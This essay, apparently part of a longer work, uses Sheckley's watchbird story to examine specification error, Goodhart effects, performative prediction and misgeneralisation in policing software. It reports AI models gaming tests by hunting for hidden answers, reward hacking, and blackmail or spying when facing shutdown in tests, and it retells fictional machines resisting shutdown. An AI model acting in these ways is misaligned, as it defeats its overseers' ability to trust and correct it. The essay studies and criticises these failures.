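At first the birds do well. One shocks a panicking robber who is about to shoot a grocer. Another identifies a hired killer who feels nothing and gives off no signal, and kills him when he keeps reaching for his gun. Violent crime falls by half, then further.

Then a bird knocks out a slaughterhouse worker. Others interrupt an execution, stop a farmer from whipping his horse, and keep hunters and fishermen from their work. A mild shock from a bird kills an old man with a weak heart as he tries to swat a fly. The government orders a temporary shutdown, and the factories start switching birds off as they come in for repair. The remaining birds then class themselves as living organisms, resist the engineers and stop returning to the factories.

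One bird drives a surgeon away from the operating table, and the patient dies. Another prevents a tired driver from turning off his engine. Eventually farmers can't plough, because the birds treat the Earth as a living organism. By the birds' own count, murders have risen sharply since they began work, so they conclude that their methods have failed and begin giving lethal shocks.

| Step in the story | Main cause |
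|---|---|
| Identifying the killer who gives no signal | No fault: the learning works as intended |
| Stopping slaughter, whipping, hunting and fishing | Bad specification: the definition protects every living organism |
| Stopping the execution | Bad specification: there is no exception for lawful killing |
| Stopping the surgeon | Bad specification and misgeneralisation |
| Protecting themselves, cars and the Earth | Misgeneralisation of "living organism" |
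| Ignoring deaths from hunger | Bad specification: only acts count |
| Treating a higher murder count as failure | Goodhart effect |
| Letting more people kill each other | Mostly lack of capacity |

The birds apply their definition correctly to the slaughterhouse worker, who stops the functions of living organisms all day, which the designers told them to prevent. The surgeon fits the definition less clearly. An incision breaks living tissue, but the definition begins with an "act of violence", and few people would call an operation violent. The birds seem to have learned that cutting someone open is violent, a rule that worked well for knife attacks but poorly for surgery.

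The designers never defined "living organism", so the watchbirds extend the term by resemblance. They classify themselves as living because they carry out most of the functions of living things. They then include cars, which are made of metal and run, as watchbirds do. Each addition resembles something already in the category, but after a few steps the newest ones have almost nothing in common with a human victim. Researchers have produced simpler cases of misgeneralisation in real trained systems.

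The birds can resist being switched off without fearing death. They have an order to return to the factory and a stronger order to preserve life, so they disobey the first once they count themselves as alive. Misgeneralisation creates this conflict, but the designers chose which order had priority.

The rising murder count is the clearest Goodhart effect. Suppose a city had 100 murders a year and the birds cut that to 25. If they then start counting the slaughter of 10,000 farm animals, their total rises to 10,025. People are much safer, but the count is about a hundred times higher than before. This is the causal form of Goodhart's Law, because the birds' own search for more murders breaks the link between the count and the harm. Registered crime in Lahore rose after the new database arrived for a similar reason, though there the extra crimes were real and officers had previously ignored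 them.

A police captain later reports that homicide has gone up by 50%. One of his officers says the birds are too busy guarding cars and "slugging spiders" to protect people. Chicago had the same problem when police cars answering gunshot alerts were unavailable for other emergencies. But distraction explains only part of the increase, because birds that did nothing would let murder return to its old level, and the captain says there is now more than ever. The rest could be due to food running short, or to the captain having moved most of his homicide detectives to other work when the birds arrived.

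The birds don't respond to hunger itself, because their definition of murder covers only acts. This is fairly close to ordinary usage, since few people would call a failed harvest murder. The designers' mistake was to give the birds nothing to weigh against preventing murder. Adding omissions to the definition might have made things worse, since a bird could then shock anyone who walked past a beggar.

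The failure as a whole passes the earlier test for a proxy failure, because people would be better off if the system pursued its target less aggressively. In a country with 10,000 murders a year, birds that used only the signal would leave about 3,000. Birds that learned eventually leave 15,000, if the captain's figure holds nationally, and also cause a famine. The definition was flawed from the start, but the flaw became dangerous only when the engineers tried to prevent the last 30% of murders.

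### Would a good definition make the machines unnecessary?

Macintyre eventually admits that the designers should have qualified the conditions. Gelsen runs one of the seven companies and began to have doubts only days before the government approved the project. He replies that they would first need to know "just why and what murder is", and that if they knew that, they wouldn't need the watchbirds.

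The second part doesn't follow. Courts have had usable definitions of murder for centuries, and people still commit it. Police can know that an attack is murder and still arrive too late to stop it, which is why the engineers made the detectors fly. Gelsen has a better case about *why* people kill, because a society that understood the causes might prevent many murders by other means. Even then, understanding a cause may not be enough to remove it, since men keep drinking even when they know that it makes them violent.

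Gelsen also asks too much of a definition. He is right that a perfect one is out of reach, but a decent one would have avoided most of the disaster. Protecting only human beings would have prevented the trouble with slaughterhouses, horses, fish, flies, cars and ploughs, and the birds would have had no reason to defend themselves. The execution and the operation would still be problems, and so would self-defence, which the story never mentions. Engineers could write exceptions for those, but they would never finish the list, because somebody will always think of another case, like the passer-by who cracks a man's ribs while restarting his heart.

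His argument is stronger for individual decisions. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, points out that nobody could tell real screeners after every check whether they were right. Anyone who already knew the answer wouldn't need a screener. But a manager could find out how often the staff miss fakes without knowing the answer every time, by slipping some known fakes into the queue.

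### The machines that hunt the machines

Gelsen proposes letting the watchbirds wear out, which Macintyre expects to take up to a year. The government instead orders the companies to build Hawks, faster armoured machines that hunt watchbirds. Like the watchbirds, the Hawks can learn. The designers leave out restricting circuits to save time and reject remote control as too slow. In the last lines of the story, a Hawk discovers that there are other living organisms to kill.

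Gelsen's plan is hard to defend, though Sheckley seems to side with him. Famine has already begun in parts of the country, and a year without ploughing or harvesting could kill far more people than murderers ever did, so the government is right to want something faster.

The Hawks might have provided it. They destroy 72 watchbirds one day and 50 the next. If those are national totals and there are 5,000 watchbirds, the Hawks would destroy them all in about three months at a steady 60 a day. The designers also have a reason to let the Hawks learn, because the watchbirds are learning to take cover.

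They repeat their mistake. After seeing a loose idea of a living organism spread from people to cars, they build the Hawk, another learning machine with no firm limit on its targets, this time designed to kill. A Hawk that wore out after a month, or that could attack only the source of a watchbird's transmissions, would have been much safer. Shut-down controls and human review would have helped with both machines.

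### Where the story stacks the deck

The watchbirds go into service nationwide within weeks. A trial in one farming county would probably have exposed the slaughterhouse problem in days. This part of the story has a real parallel, since Australia expanded Robodebt despite discouraging results from its pilots.

The birds' learning is less believable, because it only ever widens the definition. They can work out that the Earth is alive, but they never learn a single exception, however many fishermen complain. A real system that learned from its cases could also learn from its mistakes, if somebody labelled them. The birds' reasoning is also selective. Once they class themselves as living organisms, their own killings fit the definition of murder, so they should start stopping one another, which would end the story. Perhaps the provision that lets them kill murderers exempts them, but Sheckley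 never deals with the question.

Sheckley also makes the machines unrealistically accurate. Before the learning circuits take over, the bodily signal seems never to pick out an innocent person. Suppose a city of a million people has 50 attempted murders a year, and a detector catches 70% of them but also reacts wrongly to one resident in a million each day. It would shock 35 would-be murderers a year and 365 innocent people. A real detector could therefore do a lot of harm even with a good definition of murder, without the widening that causes the disaster in the story.

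### People also widen categories

The birds widen their definition by extrapolating from loose wording. People may instead widen theirs because the thing they are looking for has become rare. *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (Levari, Gilbert and colleagues, 2018) reports seven studies that tested this on Harvard students.

In the first study, each student saw 1,000 dots, one at a time, in shades from very purple to very blue, and said whether each one was blue. For the comparison group, half the dots came from the blue end of the range throughout. For the others, the share was 50% for the first 200 dots, then fell in steps to 6% by dot 351 and stayed there. The comparison group judged the last 200 dots by much the same standard as the first 200. The other students began to call dots blue that they had earlier said were not blue. The researchers described this pattern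 in more detail for the second study, where the change occurred among the ambiguous shades in the middle of the range.

| Students, including comparison groups | What they judged | Share of targets, from start to end | What happened to the category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | Whether a dot was blue | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 39 | The same, after a warning that blue dots would become rarer | 50% to 6% | Widened |
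| 91 | The same, with some told to be consistent and some also offered a prize for it | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 37 | The same, with a sudden drop for some | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 22 | The same, with blue dots becoming more common | 6% to 50% | Narrowed |
| 48 | Whether a computer-generated face was a threat | 50% to 6% | Widened |
| 84 | Whether an ethics board should reject a proposed experiment | 33% to 4% | Widened |

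The prize was $10 for each of the five most consistent students. Judging by the regression coefficients, the prize made the shift about 30% smaller, while students told to be consistent but offered no prize shifted more than students given no instruction. In the last study, the students became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, such as one to give people a plant as an itching remedy when it causes itching.

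One possible explanation is that people compare each example with recent ones. Suppose a person sees ten dots, of which five are blue, four are purple and one is borderline. The borderline dot is the sixth bluest. If only one dot is blue and eight are purple, the same borderline dot is the second bluest, so it looks bluer than before.

Levari and colleagues warn that people who reduce a problem may fail to notice their success, because they judge each new case against a milder background. The watchbirds make the same mistake when they treat their murder count as a sign of failure. The paper also gives an example from policing, saying that an officer's idea of assault should not grow to include jaywalking just because violent crime has fallen. But its studies did not test police officers, and the students widened their categories only into doubtful cases, such as calling a bluish purple blue,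 which is a much smaller step than calling jaywalking assault.

People may not widen a category if they are told whether each answer was right. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, ran a similar dot experiment online and analysed the results of 51 people. Each person did the task twice, once with feedback after every dot and once without. After the first 200 dots, the share that were blue fell from 50% to 10%. People widened the category when they had no feedback, as in the earlier studies, but narrowed it and called fewer dots blue when they had feedback.

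Lyu and colleagues suggest that people without feedback notice they are saying "yes" less often and try to compensate, while people with feedback notice that most of their mistakes are now false alarms and become more cautious. In a second experiment, with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had done the task with feedback didn't widen the category after the feedback stopped.

The widening may also be weaker outside the original tasks. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a large online study of judgements about skin lesions, found only a slight widening without feedback, which was not statistically significant. Software doesn't necessarily behave as people do. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, trained a very small neural network on 1,000 examples in which one category became rare halfway through. When they tested it on data where that category was rare,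 it recognised only 61% of the rare items but nearly all the common ones, so it had narrowed the category. The network had received correct answers during training, which makes it more like the people who got feedback.

Much of the feedback police get is one-sided. If officers pass over a man who later kills someone, newspapers will report it, but if they search a driver for no good reason, usually nobody reports it. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* describes a breast-screening experiment in which exaggerated feedback about missed cases made people too ready to report cancer, even though it was rare. An agency that hears mainly about the offenders it missed might widen its idea of a suspect in the same way, though the experiment didn't test that.

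### Border Patrol and drivers' finances

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that the US Border Patrol's Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams study people's financial activity and other data, then pass names to local police. The police stop drivers whom nobody suspects of a specific crime. According to Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, reporters identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, and the agency wouldn't say whether there were more.

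According to the reports, a highway patrol sergeant pulled Kyle Olson over as he drove across Montana in May 2026, giving an obstructed number plate as the reason. A Border Patrol analyst had already looked at Olson's criminal history, noticed financial patterns that he associated with drug trafficking, and tipped off the sergeant. The authorities charged Olson with driving under the influence and later with possessing marijuana with intent to distribute. The New Republic's *Secret DHS Unit Pulling People Over Based on Their Financial Data* reports that the cannabis products in his car came from his job at a licensed farm in California and that he was taking them home to Wisconsin.

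It isn't clear how automated any of this was. Techdirt's *Predictive policing stories* describes the government feeding bank records in bulk into an algorithm, but the official document it quotes mentions only an analyst reviewing "law enforcement-sensitive databases". Border Patrol's older programme for tracking number plates certainly uses software. *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025) reports that an algorithm flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route.

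In WVIA's *A look at the secretive unit inside Department of Homeland Security* (2026), a radio interviewer suggested to Joseph Cox, who broke the story, that the Montana stop had worked. Cox agreed this was a fair point but said a search in Texas had targeted an innocent man. He was apparently referring to Alek Schott, whom deputies held by the roadside for more than an hour in 2022. But Border Patrol had singled Schott out because he made an overnight trip towards the border, so his case concerns the number-plate programme and provides little evidence about the financial searches.

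Nobody has published a reliable success rate for either programme. Tau and Burke quote a former agent who said that 85% of his number-plate leads turned up contraband, and a former official elsewhere who knew of no seizures based on travel patterns alone. After finding nothing in Schott's car, the deputy said that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens". One arrest in Montana can't establish a success rate without a count of the stops that found nothing.

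The Olson case is evidence of a broad search. The analyst searched financial records, and people under no specific suspicion, for signs of drug trafficking, an offence that Border Patrol has pursued for years. Showing that the category had widened would require evidence that the agency now suspects people for behaviour it used to ignore.

The number-plate programme is a closer parallel. Border Patrol sets its own criteria for suspicious driving, which have included using back roads, renting a car and making a short trip to the border region. Illegal crossings have fallen to historic lows, which has freed agents to work far inland. Levari and colleagues created a similar condition in the laboratory, where people kept looking for something that had become rare.

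But Tau and Burke date the programme's expansion to about 2020, years before crossings reached those lows. Extra agents can also stop more drivers without any change in what counts as suspicious. And the government sent those agents inland deliberately, whereas the students in the experiments changed their standards despite being told not to. The evidence so far is consistent with a broad search by an agency with a growing remit. It doesn't establish whether the agency's idea of a suspect has widened too.

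An auditor could check whether the definition has widened by applying today's criteria to drivers whom analysts looked at and left alone in 2020, and counting how many would be flagged. Border Patrol refuses to disclose those criteria. *CBP's Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data*, an October 2026 analysis by the privacy group EPIC, noted that the agency had also refused to say how it got the financial records. Court files may not help much either, because the officer who makes the stop can record an obstructed number plate as the reason.

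## Why systems drift after deployment

An agency's idea of a suspect can widen while its software stays the same. Software can also go wrong while the agency's ideas stay the same. Both are kinds of *drift*, a growing gap after deployment between what a system does and what its designers meant it to do. Drift has four main causes:

| Cause | Policing example | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|
| The world changes | More people work from home, so burglars switch from houses to offices | Forecasts get worse everywhere, including places where the police never acted on them |
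| The system changes the world | Patrols add drug offences to the records of the streets the software chose | Records change on those streets but not on similar streets left out at random |
| The system learned the wrong rule | A program meant to spot drug couriers has learned to spot one highway | Errors cluster in cases where the two differ, even when engineers rerun the program on old records |
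| Users put it to new uses | Officers treat the number of gunshot alerts in an area as evidence about a pedestrian | Logs show people using the output for decisions that nobody tested it for |

The right repair depends on the cause of the drift. Retraining on recent data is sensible if burglars have moved to offices, but if patrols produced the new data, retraining may build the error into the model. Suppose a force withholds its forecasts from 20 randomly chosen districts out of 100, then records 30% fewer burglaries than the software predicted. If the shortfall is the same in all 100 districts, burglary itself has probably changed. If it appears only in the 80 districts that used the forecasts, the patrols probably caused it, either by deterring burglars or by changing what people report.

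A system may have a wrong rule from the first day but do no visible damage until it encounters cases that the rule handles badly. People may also use a system in new ways without changing its software, as some Chicago officers apparently did when they treated the Strategic Subject List as a source of suspects.

### When a model shapes its own data

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) models the second cause mathematically. It calls a prediction *performative* when acting on it changes the outcome it predicts. A bank that charges a borrower more interest because it predicts a default makes that default more likely, and a patrol sent because of a crime forecast may deter the crime.

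Write θ for a model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once an agency uses that model. The loss, ℓ(z; θ), is the penalty for the model's error on a case z. Retraining chooses the settings that would have done best on the latest data:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θₜ)

A model is *performatively stable* if retraining it on the data it helped to produce gives back the same model.

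Whether repeated retraining reaches such a model depends on three numbers. The first, ε, is the most the data can move when the settings change by one unit. The second, γ, is the least curvature the loss can have, so a large γ means that the penalty rises steeply as the settings move away from the best ones. The third, β, is the fastest rate at which the slope of the loss can change as the settings or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point if

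ε < γ/β

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If any of the conditions fails, retraining may never settle.

For a model that forecasts one average and is trained to minimise squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. In crime forecasting, this means one extra predicted offence must lead to less than one extra recorded offence.

Suppose residents of an estate report 30 offences a month however many patrols there are. The police send patrols in proportion to the forecast, and officers discover another 0.4 offences for each offence forecast. After an unusual summer, the software forecasts 80. The next month's records show 30 + 0.4 × 80 = 62 offences, so the software, refitted to those records, forecasts 62. The next three forecasts are 54.8, 51.9 and 50.8. If the first forecast had been 20, the next three would have been 38,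 45.2 and 48.1. Either way the forecasts approach 50, because a forecast of 50 leads to 30 + 0.4 × 50 = 50 recorded offences.

If officers discovered 1.2 offences for each one in the forecast, the sequence would run 80, 126, 181, 247 and keep growing until the force had no more officers to send.

Sharp cut-offs can also stop forecasts from settling as software is retrained. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, a street has a burglary on every night without a patrol and none on nights with one, and the police patrol it whenever the forecast chance of burglary is at least 50%. Software that looks only at the previous night will alternate between two forecasts forever. After a burglary it forecasts 100%, so a patrol comes and nothing happens. It then forecasts 0%, so no patrol comes and there is a burglary. Patrol maps do have cut-offs. In the crime-prediction system that *FairSense*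 (2025) simulates, extra officers go to the 50 highest-ranked cells, so a tiny change in a forecast can decide whether a cell gets any.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that many ordinary learning methods stabilize anyway. If the software on this street averages all past nights, its forecasts run 100%, 0%, 50%, 33%, 50%, 40%, 50%, 43% and approach 50%. The theorem covers any method with *no regret*, meaning that over time its average error becomes no worse than that of the best single fixed model on the same data. A random mixture of the models such a method produces is stable, however people respond to the predictions. This is good evidence that retraining does not normally cause runaway loops.

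But the street in the example still has a burglary every other night. The 50% forecast is right on average, and nightly patrols would have prevented every burglary.

### Stable, accurate and harmful

The estate's forecast has the same weakness. Once it reaches 50 offences a month, it matches the records exactly, but 20 of those offences are recorded only because the forecast sent officers to find them. Suppose residents of a second estate also report 30 offences a month, but officers search less intensively there and discover only 0.1 offences for each one forecast. Its forecast settles at 33. Both forecasts match their own data, yet the first estate gets 50% more patrols than the second, and retraining will not correct this. If the extra discoveries are mostly cannabis possession, residents of the first estate may be searched more with no reduction in burglary.

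A stable model can therefore do harm indefinitely, because the police judge it only on data it helped to produce.

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, is more optimistic. Hardt argues that retraining is drawn towards the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, such as the 30 offences residents report, even when the model's own influence is much stronger. The method adds a penalty for large predictions. If s is the independent part, b the strength of the feedback and δ the size of the penalty, then

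next forecast = (s + b × current forecast) / (1 + δ)

The forecasts converge whenever the absolute value of b is less than 1 + δ. With δ = 0.8, the runaway sequence of 80, 126 and 181 becomes 80, 70 and 63, and eventually settles at 50. An estate with half as many reports would settle at 25, so the software would rank the two estates correctly.

That works when the feedback is equally strong everywhere. Hardt's formulas allow it to vary, and each place's forecast is then scaled by a different amount. For the two estates that officers search with different intensity, the same penalty would cut the gap between the forecasts from 50% to about 21%. The independent part may also be inaccurate. If residents of one estate report only half their burglaries, retraining will settle on the half they report. If officers' discoveries are the only data, as in the simplest urn model, there may be no independent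 part.

Hardt also offers a way to measure the feedback. In the first example, the forecast fell by 18 in one round and by 7.2 in the next, so the feedback strength is 7.2/18, or 0.4. A police force could use this figure to work back to the 30 reported offences. But the calculation fails if anything else changes between rounds, as usually happens in a real city.

Choosing the most accurate model can make things worse. Perdomo and colleagues call a model *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest error on the data that its own use produces. In a policing version of their biased-coin example, half the people on file carry a flag. If the police ignored the scores, 70% of flagged people and 30% of the others would be arrested within a year. Acting on the scores moves each group's arrest rate further from 50%, by a fifth of the distance between its predicted rate and 50%.

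The stable model predicts a 75% chance of arrest for flagged people, and 75% are arrested. The optimal model predicts 83%, and 77% are arrested. Its prediction is too high, but its average squared error is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because it pushes the two groups' arrest rates further apart, which makes arrests easier to predict. A police force that chose software only by its accuracy in use would choose the model that led to more arrests of flagged people.

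When a model has little influence on its data, the stable and optimal models are close together. But Farina and Perdomo note that in the worst cases, a stable model has the highest error of any model on the data it produces.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, describe a hypothetical hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to dying cancer patients. It reserves the treatment for those whom a model expects to live longest. The model has correctly learned that fast-growing tumours mean shorter survival. But those tumours also respond best to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the people it would have helped. They die sooner, and the model now separates long from short survival better than before.

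A mentoring scheme for young offenders could go wrong in the same way. Suppose everyone has a mentor, and 40% of high scorers reoffend compared with 20% of low scorers. The police then reserve mentors for low scorers, who seem more likely to stay out of trouble. Reoffending among high scorers rises to 60%, which makes the score look more accurate. If instead nobody had a mentor at first and the police gave them to high scorers, reoffending in that group would fall from 60% to 40%, and the score would look less accurate because the scheme was working.

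*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) warns against treating performative prediction as Goodhart's law under a new name. Data can shift without anyone manipulating a measure, as when a navigation app sends so many drivers down a quiet road that it jams. This distinguishes performative prediction from the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, but not from the causal form, which doesn't require cheating either. A better reason to separate the two ideas is that some predictions make themselves come true, which strengthens the link between the score and the recorded outcome even if the harm the police care about does not change.

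### The coin at the end of the level

A system can also learn the wrong rule from good data. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game with computer-generated levels. The player starts on the left and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a program to play a video game using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. The program got 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level, the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, the program still dodged enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

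This is *misgeneralisation*, in which behaviour that was right on the training cases carries over to new cases in a way the designers did not want. The reward was correct and the agent kept all its skill, but it had learned to go right instead of to get the coin.

Good test scores could not have shown whether the agent had learned to head for the coin or just to head right. Developers usually test a program on cases it has not seen, which here would mean new levels from the same generator. But the coin would be at the right-hand end of those levels too, so both kinds of agent would reach it and score the same, however many levels were tested. To tell them apart, the researchers needed levels where the coin was not at the end.

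How often an agent gets the coin means little without a baseline, because an agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a later experiment in which an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the coin in 59% of the altered levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. The small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

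More varied training can help a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to go for it. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. The problem was harder to fix in mazes, where an agent trained with cheese always in the upper right corner kept heading there until the cheese was spread over a fairly large area during training.

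A program trained on police data could easily learn where officers searched instead of what distinguishes offenders. Suppose a force trains a program on 200 convicted drug couriers and 10,000 ordinary drivers. Officers caught all the couriers on one highway because that was where they were looking. The program can do well by flagging people who drive on that highway at night. Testing it on couriers held out of the training data would not expose the problem, since officers caught them on the same highway. When the force starts using the program across the state, it will flag night-shift workers on their way home and miss couriers on other roads.

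### Reward hacking

The CoinRun designers rewarded what they wanted, but the agent learned something else. In *reward hacking*, the reward leaves something out, and the learner finds high-scoring behaviour its designers did not want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists misgeneralisation among the closely related names for the problem, but the remedies differ. More varied levels helped the CoinRun agent, but would do little for a learner whose reward was wrong in every level.

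Wang and colleagues attribute reward hacking to compression. A reward reduces the many things designers care about to one number, so good and bad behaviour can get the same score. A learner that searches hard enough will find the bad behaviour if it is easier. In police statistics, catching a burglar and wrongly declaring that no burglary took place can both count as clearing the case.

The best-known measurements come from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Developers were then training language models using a *reward model*, a second network that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. Gao and colleagues studied what happens as a language model optimises harder for that prediction. Asking people about every answer would have cost too much, so they replaced the human judges with a large reward model and treated its scores as the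 gold standard. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then used most of those labels to train other reward models, most of them much smaller, as proxies.

They optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the language model itself changes to earn higher scores. In both cases, the gold score rose at first and later fell. If d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original model, the curves are

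best-of-n: gold score = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(a − b·log d)

where a sets the early gains and b sets how quickly they turn into losses. For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms.

With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a gold score of 0.83. The gold score peaks at 1.00 with the best of about 150 and falls to 0.66 with the best of 60,000, even though that answer has the highest proxy score.

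Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger proxies with more training data did better. Penalising the language model for moving away from its starting point gave no better trade-off than stopping early. The researchers also pointed out that, as on the watch list, bell-curve noise alone would slow the gains but never reverse them, so something else must have caused the fall.

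These curves are dated because they come from language models of the GPT-3 generation. The study also used another model as its gold standard, so it did not measure what people wanted.

### How far bad habits and good ones spread

By 2026, developers were training many models on tasks that software grades, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave recent coding models 20 hard tasks from three large open-source projects and ran each model three times on each task. Gui removed the later versions of the projects, which contained the real solutions, and blocked the network, so there was no answer to find. Nearly every model looked for one anyway, in the project's history, in its hidden storage or elsewhere on the disk. The models typically tried to solve the task themselves first and searched when they got stuck, mostly on the hardest tasks.

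Gui thinks the models learned this from training tasks that accidentally included the answers. That is plausible, but Gui studied finished models and did not vary their training. Gui also chose tasks hard enough to provoke cheating, so the results don't show how common it is in everyday work. Some behavior that Gui counts as the most serious kind of cheating, such as listing the machine's installed libraries, could be ordinary engineering.

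It is less clear whether a model that learns to cheat gets worse in other ways. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes two studies with very different answers. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving dangerous advice on unrelated subjects. In August 2026, researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks but, like the ordinary version, refused to help with a terrorist plot. However, when the researchers told it that its response would be graded and made the grader clearly visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused.

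Good behaviour may be just as tied to its setting. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), written on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". This training is meant to make a model behave as its developers intend, but efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

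In a more encouraging recent result, OpenAI added a small amount of training on traits such as truthfulness and fairness to its usual process, and the model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers show small doses of "beneficial trait" training make AI models broadly safer*. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on deception and reward hacking.

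Explaining the reasons for a rule seems to help too. The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why those values matter* reports an experiment in which two models read documents about their intended values before they saw examples of the right behaviour. The researchers then tested them in scenarios where they faced shutdown and could blackmail or spy. One model's rate of harmful behaviour fell from 54% to 7%, and the other's from 68% to 5%. The researchers had not tried the method under the stronger pressure of reinforcement learning.

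In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems devise training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the systems had not used, in longer simulated conversations and on larger models.

These findings are compatible with Lindsey's remark, because Lindsey said "often", not "always". They show that good behaviour can spread well beyond the training examples and that the choice of training makes a large difference. But Chen and colleagues studied only failures that benchmarks already measure. A new benchmark, like a new CoinRun level, exposes a wrong rule only if it includes a case where the wrong rule and the right one lead to different behaviour.

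### What carries over to policing

Most police software does not choose actions by trial and error. PredPol does not try different patrols to see which ones raise its score, so it cannot arrive at a way to raise the score without doing the job, as a coding model can. Speed cameras and Robodebt's income averaging do not learn at all.

| Cause of drift | Fixed rule, such as a speed camera | Refitted model, such as a patrol map or risk score | System that learns by acting |
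|---|---|---|---|
| The world changes | Yes | Yes, until the next refit | Yes |
| The system changes the world | Yes, but the rule stays the same | Yes, and refitting can build the change in | Yes, and the system may seek out changes that raise its score |
| The system learned the wrong rule | No, because people wrote the rule | Yes, by relying on a misleading feature | Yes, and it may pursue the wrong aim skilfully |
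| Users put it to new uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward hacking | Only by people | Only by people | Yes |

The theory of performative prediction applies most directly to models that are refitted on new data, and only when their forecasts affect that data. Drug forecasts are more exposed to this feedback than burglary forecasts because drug records depend more on where police patrol. Under the theory, a forecast can also stop changing and still be wrong about crime, so a police force should not treat a steady patrol map as proof that the forecast is accurate.

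Misgeneralisation applies to risk scores in a weaker form, because a score has no aim of its own. But a score can still depend on a feature that accompanies danger only in its training records, like the couriers' highway. Langosco and colleagues note that a wrong goal is hard to distinguish from a lack of ability in models that only make predictions. The distinction hardly matters for policing, because officers stop the same people either way.

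Even a system that doesn't learn can drift when people put it to new uses, and this may be the most immediate risk. Police in south-west England, for example, tried to extend a child-exploitation model beyond Bristol without the council data it had relied on.

The evidence on reward hacking applies least to policing, but people can still search for high scores themselves. A police force that tests many tools and keeps the one with the highest score is doing best-of-n selection. Gao and colleagues' curves come from language models, so the force cannot use them to predict when further selection would start to make actual performance worse.

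The risk would be much greater with software that dispatched patrols, learned from the results and was rewarded for reducing recorded crime. Suppose officers on a corner prevent one robbery and discover five drug offences each week. Without them, the records would show one more robbery and five fewer drug offences, or four fewer crimes in total. A program that tried different patrols would soon learn to keep officers away from the corner. An automated investigator rewarded for clearing cases might learn to class difficult reports as unfounded. Sheckley's watchbirds are also systems of this kind.

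## Ways to limit the damage, and what each costs

Software rewarded for a low crime count may keep officers away from a robbery-prone corner because the drug offences they discover there raise the count. A police force could prevent this by leaving those offences out of the count, but then nothing in the software's reward would stop it from sending officers there to search every passer-by.

### Measuring the harm that enforcement does

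An agency can measure the damage its enforcement causes as well as the harm it is trying to prevent. Chicago could have tracked delays in responding to other emergency calls as well as the guns officers recovered after gunshot alerts. Australia could have counted the people who received a Robodebt demand but owed nothing. This mainly guards against causal Goodhart effects, where enforcement itself does the damage.

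Accuracy figures can hide the damage a prediction causes. At the National Academies workshop, the computer scientist Elissa Redmiles cited the shooting of Robert McDaniel in Chicago as a case in which a prediction that somebody would be involved in a shooting led to one. If she is right, that shooting would count as a correct prediction in the software's accuracy figures. Elizabeth Joh, a law professor, told the workshop that regulators weigh a drug's costs and benefits before the public can buy it, whereas police forces generally adopt new technology without such an analysis.

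The evidence for this remedy is mostly indirect. In the violence-prevention programme that used hospital data, for example, admissions revealed a fall in violence that police records did not show. Extra measures cost money, and somebody has to decide how many delayed calls to accept for each recovered gun. Each new measure can also become a target. Manheim suggests that designers imagine how people might game a measure before adopting it, and warns that the qualities of a good measure conflict. A secret measure, for instance, is harder to game, but people are less likely to trust it.

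### Checking some cases at random

Software learns mostly from data about the people and places an agency already suspects, and random checks add data about everyone else. Suppose a benefits office examines 1,000 of its 50,000 claims at random and finds errors in 30. It can estimate that 3% of all claims contain errors, give or take one percentage point. If 6% of the claims its software flags contain errors, the software finds errors at about twice the rate of random selection. The random sample will also include some errors the software missed.

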